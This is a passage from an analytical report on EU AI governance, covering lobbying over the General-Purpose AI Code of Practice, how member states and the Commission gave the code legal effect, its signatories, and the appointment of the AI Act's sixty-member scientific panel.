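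The negotiators objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They said they had never intended this when they agreed on the law. They argued that a code of practice could not narrow a text that the Parliament and the Council had adopted, and called the attempt "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. As hypothetical examples, they described a provider that adopted more extreme political positions and one whose model made it easier for a foreign state to manipulate an election. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they also asked Virkkunen to reject the code "if necessary".

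This was a kind of threat, because the code needed the Commission's approval as well as the companies' signatures. The Commission declined to take a position until it had the final draft. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the date Meyer gives for the letter and was optimistic afterwards. He thought American pressure might have contributed to the changes, but that it was "very naive" to hope such concessions would satisfy the Trump administration.

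### April: a withdrawal and a letter from Washington

Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the code did not contain "a single concrete provision" to protect access to reliable information, and that the organisation had not been heard and would not play the useful idiot. The organisation also warned of deepfakes and mass disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It gave up its chance to comment in the last round, but its departure drew attention to a subject that the chairs had been cutting back since December.

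Other groups stayed and asked for specific changes. The policy organisation interface wanted the code to require third-party assessment of models by default, with an exemption only for providers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, so that companies could trust the people who tested their models.

The US government's Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, opposing adoption of the code in its current form. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported the letter on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, and a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving it. According to a person who spoke to Volpicelli and colleagues, the US officials called the code excessively burdensome, criticised the AI Act as a whole and offered help from their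 own technology experts. The same week, the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under other rules, and a White House spokesman called the fines "economic extortion".

The letter is not public, and reports of it differ. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the Americans insisted that the Commission withdraw the code. The two news organisations with their own sources describe a narrower demand for changes, much like Kaplan's in February. No account mentions a request about the list of systemic risks or about external evaluators.

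### Why the chairs missed the deadline

The chairs had no final text on 2 May, the legal deadline for the code. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*) that the Commission had received "a number of requests to leave the consultations open longer", but did not say who had made them. The official added that US companies were still "very proactive" and had not changed their attitude since Trump took office.

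The third draft had already come out late, and participants could comment on it until 30 March. This left less than five weeks to read the comments, revise four documents and clear the result with the Commission. A delay until late May would have been unsurprising even without lobbying.

The chairs did not finish until 10 July, however, and the lateness of the third draft does not account for the extra weeks. Goethe University blames coordination with the Commission, while Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* stresses the many criticisms and an "intense lobbying campaign" by large technology companies. Both explanations can be true, because officials in several departments would have needed more time to agree on a text that the US government and the Act's negotiators were attacking from opposite sides.

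### June and July: calls for a pause

In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to resist the companies. Other critics were also suspicious of the last weeks of drafting, when no new text was public. The human rights organisation WITNESS later condemned a "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

European companies then asked the Commission to delay the law itself. Kaplan later said, in a statement reproduced by TipRanks, that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and BNP, had signed a letter in early July calling on the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European AI companies wanted a two-year postponement and that the Commission declined.

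This campaign shows that European companies, and not only American ones, lobbied against the EU's AI rules. Most of the firms Kaplan named use AI in their products and are not known for building frontier models, so they had more to fear from the Act's rules on high-risk AI than from the code. Their letter came too late to have much influence on the code, which the Commission published the same month. It was more successful against the high-risk rules, most of which the EU postponed a year later.

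Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the finished code either. He said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

### What each version required

Two provisions help test whether these demands changed the text: the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess, and the duty to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model before release.

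| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks to fundamental rights | External evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify further risks, such as mass surveillance | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts |
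| Second draft, December 2024 | The same subjects in five categories, with automated AI research under loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider them when looking for further systemic risks | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four categories, without discrimination | Signatories may choose to consider them | Required by default, with exceptions |
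| Final text, July 2025 | The same four categories | Signatories must examine whether their model poses such risks at a systemic level | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, had a very broad entry on manipulation, covering disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The chairs also asked participants how the list should deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

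A month later, the chairs had dropped the references to disinformation and the media and confined the entry to large-scale, harmful manipulation. They now listed invasions of privacy and images of child abuse among the additional risks. They kept discrimination on the main list but excluded intentional misuse of a model. The changes that most concerned Reporters Without Borders thus date from December 2024, before Trump's inauguration and Kaplan's speech.

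The third draft made the larger change. According to Meyer, its official summary of changes described risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The negotiators' complaint was therefore accurate for discrimination and most other harms to fundamental rights. It was less accurate for democracy, because harmful manipulation was still one of the four mandatory categories and could include large-scale manipulation of voters. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs promised to improve the text further in response to comments.

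The final chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires signatories always to assess the four named risks on the short list. They must also draw up their own list of possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples. Each signatory then decides for itself which of the risks on its list are systemic. It must now consider discrimination, but can leave it out of the full assessment if it finds its model's biases too minor or too ordinary to count.

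### Did lobbying shorten the list?

The argument that the companies influenced the code rests mainly on timing and wording. Google and Microsoft had asked for assessing the risk of discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made it optional two months after the deadline for comments. Vance's speech came between the deadline and that draft. The US letter cannot have caused the change, since even the earliest accounts place it several weeks after the third draft.

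Not all the companies saw the list of risks as a priority, however. The industry paper on the second draft makes many complaints, but none about which risks are on the list. Kaplan's and Google's public objections in February were also about other things.

Another explanation is the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The negotiators relied on the part that mentions effects on fundamental rights, but the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination may not meet that requirement because simpler software can discriminate too.

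The wording of the second draft suggests that the chairs had noticed this difficulty. They described manipulation as a risk specific to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy, but attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. This made discrimination the most obvious entry to challenge as falling outside the Act's definition.

Yet the same draft is the best evidence against a purely legal explanation. The European Commission published it with the considerations that the chairs had used to select the risks. The first was that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and others included whether a provider could assess the risk and whether researchers had already shown how. The chairs applied these tests and kept discrimination on the list of risks. The Act did not change between December and March, so somebody must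 have persuaded them to interpret it differently or to give the same objection more weight.

That could have been a company, a group of companies, one of the hundreds of other participants who commented, or the AI Office, which gave the chairs legal advice and had already questioned whether the list belonged in the code. The chairs' duty of confidentiality makes it hard to find out.

A related argument was about whether discrimination begins in the model or in its use. Companies wanted the code to cover only what a provider can test in the model itself, and to leave the effects of finished products to the rules on AI systems. Whether a model discriminates often depends on who uses it, such as an employer or a bank, and for what. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took the other side and compared models to car engines, which regulators test once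 instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. The chairs had made a similar point in December, when they warned that a model could pass illegal patterns on to many downstream systems. The engine comparison fits a bias already present in the model better than one that appears only in a particular use.

The change between the third draft and the final text is easier to explain. Signatories must now examine five kinds of harm, which closely follow the definition in Article 3(65) that was at issue in the negotiators' letter. Benifei had reported progress on this point in March, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, responded publicly to the letter two days after it. She acknowledged its strong wording on the law's scope, noted its suggestions for improving the code and said the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further". The chairs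 then moved towards the negotiators' position, even though the US government had meanwhile asked for a less burdensome code.

The negotiators still got only part of what they wanted. They had written that providers "must assess and mitigate" risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but under the final text the provider decides whether such a risk is systemic. The compromise may be the most defensible interpretation of the Act, since it gives weight to both halves of the definition of systemic risk.

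### External evaluation against the companies' wishes

The chairs documented unusually well why they changed the rule on external evaluators. In a note to the second draft, they called the new wording "a direct response to feedback" from several groups. Providers had feared a licensing system and had also pointed to the shortage of qualified evaluators.

The chairs responded by limiting the duty to the two situations in the table. A company that looked for an evaluator in good faith and failed could do the assessment itself and explain why. It could also reject an evaluator's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. This is the clearest known case of providers' objections weakening a measure, and the drafters admitted it. The chairs made the change in December, before the public campaign of 2025.

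The rule became stricter after that campaign began. The third draft called on companies to have independent external experts evaluate models with systemic risk, as the British industry association techUK (2025) noted. The chairs adopted this version about a month after Google publicly attacked third-party testing, and they kept the duty in the final text despite complaints from industry bodies and the American letter. The exemption for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one resembles interface's proposal, but the second draft already contained a version of it. The other exemption, for models similar to a safe one, is more generous than interface wanted.

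The Act did not oblige the chairs to be this strict. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so a provider could argue that its own staff were enough. In the March draft, the chairs made this rule more demanding while softening the list of risks, which they probably would not have done if legal caution had been their main concern.

Company pressure alone cannot explain this combination. Critics of the chairs' worldview have suggested that the chairs cared more about testing for catastrophic risks than about discrimination, which would explain it. The chairs may also have accepted a shorter list in exchange for tougher testing, although there is no direct evidence of this. Three working groups shared responsibility for these rules, so different people may have decided each one.

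### The value of a signature

The drafters also had to take companies' objections seriously because a code that nobody signed would have failed publicly. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which allowed companies to dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They also suspect that US companies used a refusal to sign as a way to show support for their own government. They point to Meta, which announced its position months before the text was final.

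The AI Office's official gave this argument some support in May by stressing how important it was that companies sign, though the official could not predict whether they would. Peukert later remarked that the final text already took account of what each party would refuse, which also lends the argument some support. In Euronews (2025), a campaigner blamed the Commission's own "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness for opening the door to lobbyists. If so, the companies were pushing for something that part of the Commission already wanted.

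Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realised. It could approve a strict code without the companies' signatures, and companies that did not sign would still have to comply with the Act. They would also face a greater risk in American courts, where a judge might treat ignoring the code as a lack of reasonable care. This last point is speculative, since American judges do not have to adopt a European code as their standard. Approving an unsigned code would also have required the AI Office's small staff to check each company's own method of compliance, which would have been a lot of work.

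In a joint statement issued with the final text and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the nine chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Kaplan refused to sign eight days after publication, which showed that the concessions had achieved little with the company that had complained most loudly. The concessions may have mattered more to companies that had kept their objections private, such as OpenAI, which had by then announced that it would sign.

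## How member states and the Commission gave the code legal effect

The code had no legal effect of its own when the chairs delivered it on 10 July 2025. Article 53(4) of the AI Act refers to an "approved" code, and nobody had yet approved this one. The Commission and the AI Board declared it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply. Lawyers could still disagree about whether that declaration counted as approval.

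### Two procedures in one paragraph

The original Article 56(6) required an adequacy assessment and allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). National representatives can normally block such an act by a qualified majority.

| | Adequacy assessment | Approval by implementing act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, after a vote by national representatives |
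| Test | Whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 | None specified |
| Result | A published assessment | "General validity" throughout the EU |
| Use for the GPAI code | 1 August 2025 | None known |
| Since 27 July 2026 | The Commission decides alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion | Abolished |

The wording suggests that an "approved" code is one that has gone through the second procedure, the implementing act, because the verb "approve" appears only there. The Commission once seemed to agree, since an earlier version of its questions and answers linked a signatory's ability to demonstrate compliance to approval by implementing act. *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, expected an adequacy decision first and an implementing act afterwards.

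The argument for the adequacy assessment starts from the GDPR, from which Article 56 seems to borrow. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may then give the approved code general validity in a separate step. On this reading, a code under the AI Act gets its modest legal effect from the simpler procedure, and only the stronger effect requires a vote by the member states.

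It is unclear what stronger effect "general validity" would have had. A GDPR code can start with a single national authority, and general validity then extends it to the whole EU. The GPAI code applied across the EU from the start, so general validity would have added nothing unless it made the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. On that interpretation, the Commission could have used an implementing act to stop Meta from showing compliance another way, but it could then hardly have kept calling the code voluntary.

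The Commission settled on the adequacy assessment shortly before it had to decide. On 10 July, it said only that signatories could rely on the code once the member states and the Commission had endorsed it. Eight days later, in its guidelines on the scope of the GPAI rules, it said that providers could demonstrate compliance through a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

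This is probably the better interpretation because it gives each procedure a purpose, though it requires "approved" in one article to mean something other than "approve" in another. It was also convenient, because an implementing act would have been hard to adopt before 2 August. A company fined despite following the code might have asked a court to decide the question, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. By then, the Digital Omnibus had abolished the second procedure.

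Member states thereby lost the only route that required a formal vote by their representatives. Their governments agreed to this change in the Council, which adopted the Omnibus with the Parliament.

### The assessments of 1 August 2025

The Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Commission counted twelve commitments in the code and noted that the Board would publish a separate assessment. In that assessment, the Board also found that the code adequately covers the obligations.

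Under Article 56(6), the assessors had to establish only whether the code covered each statutory duty, for example whether it contained measures on cybersecurity and on reporting serious incidents. They did not have to show that these measures would reduce the risks, or that the chairs had chosen the best ones available. A code could pass even if many participants considered it too weak or too expensive.

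When the Commission approved the code, it encouraged exploring performance metrics and wider reporting in future versions, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025). The first request partly reopened the chairs' decision to drop all performance indicators, though the Commission may have wanted better indicators rather than the same ones. The request did not affect the finding of adequacy, and signatories have no duty to act on it.

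CADE notes that the Commission could reassess the code later, so the finding of adequacy is not permanent. The original Article 56(6) also required the AI Office and the Board to monitor regularly whether codes achieve their objectives, which is a stricter test than whether they cover the law.

### How closely the Board examined the text

The idea of codes for these models probably came from three national governments that had wanted the industry to regulate itself. But governments had little part in writing this code, mainly because of the timetable. The Board first met on 10 September 2024, less than three weeks before the chairs started work, and the national authorities that Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite were not yet operating.

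The Board mostly heard presentations. On 10 December 2024, the chairs reported their progress at a meeting that also covered AI literacy, cooperation with Singapore and a Council of Europe framework on AI risks, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting AI Board*. On 24 March 2025, the AI Office presented the third draft under an agenda item that covered six other subjects.

According to the minutes of the March meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), members "welcomed the progress and recent changes" in the third draft, but several wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. They also reported a shortage of resources and technical experts in their own countries. The members welcomed the draft within days of the negotiators' letter attacking it, so the governments and the parliamentarians who had made the law together seem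 to have reacted quite differently to the same text.

Outsiders cannot tell which governments were satisfied, because the minutes do not list them. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that members would have to ask explicitly to have their positions recorded. A government could therefore have had serious doubts about the code that do not appear in the minutes.

The Board and its steering group on general-purpose AI discussed the third draft more fully in an online briefing on 3 April, four days after the deadline for participants' comments. The discussion could still affect the code, because the chairs kept revising it for another three months and reduced the eighteen commitments to twelve. National officials who had studied the draft in April therefore still had many changes to review in July.

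Board members had 22 days to examine the code after its publication on 10 July, but the full Board had no regular meeting in that time. The European Commission lists a meeting on 30 June and the next one on 24 October. Members may have seen a near-final version in June. After publication, they presumably worked in writing or left the examination to the steering group.

That is long enough to compare the code with two articles of the Act, particularly for officials who knew the earlier drafts, but too short for a thorough technical review by governments that were still looking for experts. The Board's assessment is therefore good evidence that no majority of member states fundamentally objected to the code, but weak evidence that they had tested the chairs' judgement on subjects such as model evaluation or cybersecurity.

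The Board also had little practical freedom to reject the code. Rejection would have left companies without a recognised code just as their duties began, and the Act has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the Board and the AI Office. The Commission could impose common rules if the AI Office found a code inadequate, but the article attaches no such consequence to a negative view from the Board alone.

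The Board was also not fully separate from the people whose work it was judging, because the AI Office, which had organised the drafting, provides the Board's secretariat. Member states were the only assessors from outside the Commission, and they got much of their information about the code from the Commission.

The Board had more time with the EU's next AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The chairs presented their second draft to the Board in March 2026, and it already included contributions that member states had submitted through the Board, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*. The Board reviewed the final version in June, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports, and the positive assessment followed four weeks later, on 9 July. The difference suggests that the 2025 process was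 rushed more because the text was late and the institutions were new than because it used outside experts.

### Who signed

Providers could sign the code as soon as it was published, before anyone had assessed it. Twenty-six companies signed in the first weeks, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, as it had threatened.

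By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories and, separately, xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. The six companies just named were still on the list, along with Amazon, IBM, Canada's Cohere and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Meta was still absent, as were Apple, which the AI Office had reportedly invited to the provider workshops, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

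The Commission gives no reason for the lower number. The signature form lets companies withdraw within a certain period, and some small firms may have discovered that they do not count as providers of GPAI models. The total is a poor measure of the code's reach, because the safety and security chapter applies to only a handful of companies. The absence of one developer of advanced models therefore matters more than the departure of several small firms.

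Refusing to sign the code doesn't reduce Meta's duties under the Act, but it leaves the company free to argue that the Act requires less than the chairs wrote into the code, for instance on external evaluation before a model's release. A company that has promised to follow the code would find that harder to argue, even if it privately agrees with Meta.

### One code or three

xAI's choice raised a legal question that the Act does not clearly answer. Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53. This allows a small developer to sign the transparency and copyright chapters without the safety chapter. xAI did the reverse and accepted only the part of the code written for the most advanced models.

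The documents are ambiguous about whether the three chapters form one code or three. If they form one, a provider that follows only one chapter may not be adhering to the code in the sense of the Act, and the Commission could refuse to give it any credit. If they are three codes, each company can choose which to follow. The signature form commits a company to "the Code of Practice", in the singular, and each chapter refers to "this" code. But the chairs wrote the chapters separately, the Commission published them as separate files, and the Act itself switches between "code" and "codes".

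The Commission has accepted selective signing in practice. Under its guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code for the duties in that chapter. By the same logic, another provider could sign only the copyright chapter or only the transparency chapter. The rule treats companies fairly enough, since none gets credit for promises it has not made, but it weakens the code as a package. If signing had been all or nothing, xAI would have had to accept the copyright rules to get the benefits of the safety chapter.

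A court is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because signatories have no reason to challenge an arrangement that gives them more choice, and the Commission has no reason to reject signatures it has already accepted. The adequacy assessment doesn't settle it either. The chapters cover Articles 53 and 55 only together, but Article 56(6) refers to assessing "codes" in the plural, so several codes could also cover the two articles between them.

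### Who will revise the code

The AI Office's first two-yearly review of the code is due by the summer of 2027. According to the European Commission, the office may also start a formal update in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules. The chairs had called for regular reviews in a recommendation to the AI Office that they attached to the third draft.

A review does not have to lead to a new text, and no rule specifies who would write one. The chairs were appointed for a single drafting process and have no right to return. The AI Office could recruit a new group of independent experts, as it did for the code on AI-generated content. It has also reserved the right to propose a "streamlined process", which could range from a shorter consultation to amendments that officials draft themselves. A process with thirteen experts and a thousand participants would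 be excessive for small technical corrections, but not for a new list of systemic risks, given how much the first list changed under pressure.

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss what the code means and help them apply it consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The meeting also covered transparency about web crawlers and copyright reservations, where the chairs had left much to future standards.

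Such discussions are useful because companies will discover problems that nobody foresaw in 2025. They also give signatories an early influence on the next version, since experience with the rules is one of the official grounds for an update. Authors and civil society groups fought over the same passages during the drafting but are not signatories. If the AI Office chose a streamlined revision, it might start from interpretations it had already worked out with the companies.

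A revised GPAI code will probably be the first to go through the new assessment procedure. The Commission and the Board jointly assessed the code on AI-generated content on 9 July 2026, 18 days before the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force. Companies will also have to decide whether to sign the revised GPAI code, and those that find it too strict can again refuse or sign only individual chapters.

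## Recruiting the scientific panel

Member states voted on how the Commission would recruit the scientific panel, though they had no say in who wrote the code. Article 68 of the AI Act leaves the details of recruitment to an implementing act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, dated 7 March 2025.

### Nationality and gender rules

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission set the panel's size at the full 60. It selects the members and must consult the AI Board only on how many there should be.

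The Act calls for fair gender and geographical representation, and the regulation sets numerical limits for the geographical part. The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60.

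The Commission may leave a country out if no applicant from it meets the criteria, or if including one would leave important areas of expertise uncovered. The article seems to attach the same two exceptions to the upper limit, but a recital says that no country may have more than three experts "in any event". The four-fifths rule has no exception.

The gender rule is much weaker. The Commission must seek balance "to the extent possible" and must prefer the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

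Kai Zenner, who had already written about the choice of the code's chairs, blamed the national governments for the quotas. Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the governments used their vote on the regulation to press the Commission into accepting the quotas. His account may be second-hand, since he worked in the Parliament, not in the committee where the governments voted. It is still plausible, because the Commission had little reason to restrict its own choice of experts.

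### The call for experts

On 24 March 2025, the AI Office presented the AI Board with its plans for the call, according to the European Commission's minutes. At the same meeting, national officials said they were having difficulty finding technical experts. The call was open for 90 days, from 16 June to 14 September, compared with less than four weeks for candidates to chair the code of practice.

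The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) named eight fields of expertise. A candidate had to show knowledge of at least one.

| Field | Examples from the call |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, forecasts of capabilities, fundamental rights assessments |
| Risk assessment methods | Risk modelling, classifications of risks, structured arguments that a model is safe |
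| Technical risk mitigation | Safety training, filters, watermarks, incident response |
| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, discrimination |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Providers' own security | Theft or leakage of model weights, algorithms or data |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, AI that improves itself |
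| Measurement of computing power | Counting the computation used in training and verifying providers' figures |

Two of the eight fields concern cybersecurity, which did not appear in any of the biographies in the code's technical mitigation group. The last field matters for the Act's systemic risk threshold, because a provider has a reason to report a low figure for its training computation and the AI Office needs someone who can check it.

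The call also lists discrimination among the systemic risks, although the code's chairs had removed it from their list of named risks three months before the call opened. Copyright does not appear in any of the fields, even though the code has a chapter on it.

The regulation allowed a broader search, since it also mentions applied sectors and equality. The Commission concentrated on general-purpose models because the rules on them were about to apply. This was a sensible priority for the AI Office, but the panel must also support national authorities on request, and those authorities supervise products such as recruitment software. The panel may have fewer specialists in such products than the authorities need.

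Candidates needed a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. The code's chairs did not have to meet these requirements. Nobody working for or under contract to a provider of AI systems or models could join. Applications had to include a letter of motivation of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests, and the Commission would not consider incomplete ones.

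Candidates could also attach a statement of their expertise from a public authority in an EU or EEA country. This gave governments a way to support people they favoured. Zenner warned the Commission not to trust member states' recommendations blindly.

Panel members work on better terms than the chairs did. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested, and reimburses their travel. It does not pay them for attending ordinary meetings or for work the panel starts on its own initiative. Members still need another income, but an expert without a generous employer can more easily afford to take on a large task.

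Qualified candidates who did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, valid for the panel's term. If a member leaves early, the Commission can appoint a replacement from the list without a new call, and should try to preserve the mix of expertise, nationality and gender. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the names of the appointed experts but does not mention publishing the reserve list, so outsiders cannot compare the 60 members with the candidates on it.

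### Nearly nine months of waiting

Zenner wrote at the end of October 2025 that the call had attracted "hundreds of applicants". No exact figure seems to be public. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, the larger body that includes companies and civil society, received more than 700 applications for 174 places.

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the deadline. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), gives no reason for the delay. The selection was complicated because officials had to cover eight fields while observing a minimum and a maximum for each of 30 countries, and candidates had to update their declarations of interests before appointment.

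The panel's quotas were probably not the main cause of the delay, because the Advisory Forum had different selection rules and was equally late. Its call also closed in September 2025, and its members also had to wait until 1 June. The AI Office more likely caused the delay, perhaps because it lacked staff or wanted to announce both bodies together. In April 2026, civil society groups and researchers complained about the delay to the head of the AI Office. They had asked several times for a timeline without getting enough information, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

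The delay spoiled a plan for the first year of the GPAI rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had intended to rely on the panel's alerts until its enforcement powers began. The Commission thought the AI Office could act on these alerts before it gained its full powers, and hoped this would encourage companies to adopt the code.

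The plan was unrealistic from the start because the call for members was open until mid-September, so no panel could have existed in August. For ten of the twelve months, nobody could issue an alert.

### The sixty members

The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities. The totals satisfy every numerical rule, though the four-fifths requirement only by one seat.

| Group | Countries | Members |
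|---|---|---|
| Member states with three members | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Member states with two members | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| Member states with one member | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 14 |
| Other EEA countries | Iceland, Norway | 2 |
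| Countries outside the EEA | Canada, UK and US (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

All 27 member states have a national on the panel. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without the member that the regulation provides for, possibly because none of its roughly 40,000 inhabitants was a qualified applicant. Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association, like Norway and Iceland, but not to the EEA, so the Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, does not count towards the four-fifths of seats reserved for EU and EEA nationals. Zenner had wrongly included Switzerland in that share.

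The panel is far more representative of the EU than the group that wrote the code. Eighteen panel members come from the 13 states that have joined since 2004, while that group had nobody from them. Membership is not proportional to population, however, as Germany has three members and Lithuania, with fewer than three million people, has two.

According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. It also says in its announcement that the group has experience in "technical auditing" and in industry. The Commission says it considered gender balance, but its page on the panel does not include the number of women.

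Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers, lists the posts of the ten panel members who belong to it. Alessandro Abate, an Italian, is at Oxford, and José Hernández-Orallo, a Spaniard, is at Cambridge. Three others, from Ukraine, Egypt and China, have posts in Tübingen, Germany, though one also works in Toronto. The two academics in Britain count towards the European quota, while the three with posts in Germany take places for foreigners.

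ELLIS describes each researcher as "representing" a country, such as China for Zhijing Jin. This is misleading, because members serve in a personal capacity and a government has no special right to instruct its own nationals on the panel.

Some institutions have several people on the panel. The University of Cambridge names three members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two who used to work there. All five are EU nationals, and no single member state has as many nationals on the panel as this British centre has current and former staff. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has announced three members, the same three whom ELLIS lists in Tübingen. Experts who know one another can start work quickly, but they are more likely to share assumptions about which risks matter.

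Most of the praise for the appointments comes from such institutions. ELLIS, whose members make up a sixth of the panel, takes this as evidence of its researchers' quality and its own standing in European AI research. The appointments suggest that the Commission found well-regarded machine learning researchers. But institutions praising their own staff have no reason to ask whether the panel covers other fields equally well.

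### The chair and vice-chair

The panel's members recommend two of their colleagues as leaders by a simple majority, and the Commission then makes the appointments. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may reject a recommendation. The code's chairs, by contrast, were chosen by the AI Office alone.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. Moës, one of the three Belgian members, has led The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Both were in office by 16 November 2026, when they took part in an Advisory Forum meeting (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

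Neither the chair nor the vice-chair had chaired a working group on the code. They can serve in those roles for no more than two terms, or four years, while the regulation sets no such limit for ordinary members. The Commission must consult the chair before it decides which members will work on a task, which gives the chair some practical influence.

### Four experts who had written the code

Four of the code's thirteen drafters are on the panel. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung worked on the safety and security chapter, each in a different one of its three groups. The fourth, Céline Castets-Renard, worked on copyright. Neither of the experts who led the work on transparency is on the panel.

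Castets-Renard is a less obvious choice than the other three because the call did not ask for copyright expertise. She could have qualified through another subject, such as fundamental rights. Her copyright expertise is useful if a question about the copyright chapter comes up.

The four know what the code's measures were meant to achieve, which should help the AI Office when a company exploits an ambiguous phrase. But their duty of confidentiality as drafters lasts more than two years beyond the panel's first term, so they may not be able to tell colleagues fully why a measure is worded as it is.

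They may also defend their own work. If the panel has to advise on whether a measure in the code is adequate, three people who helped write the safety chapter may be slow to call it a mistake. They have four of the 60 votes, so they cannot decide the outcome, though Bengio in particular is likely to have more influence than a single vote suggests. The AI Office could reduce the problem by assigning reviews of the code to members who did not help write it.

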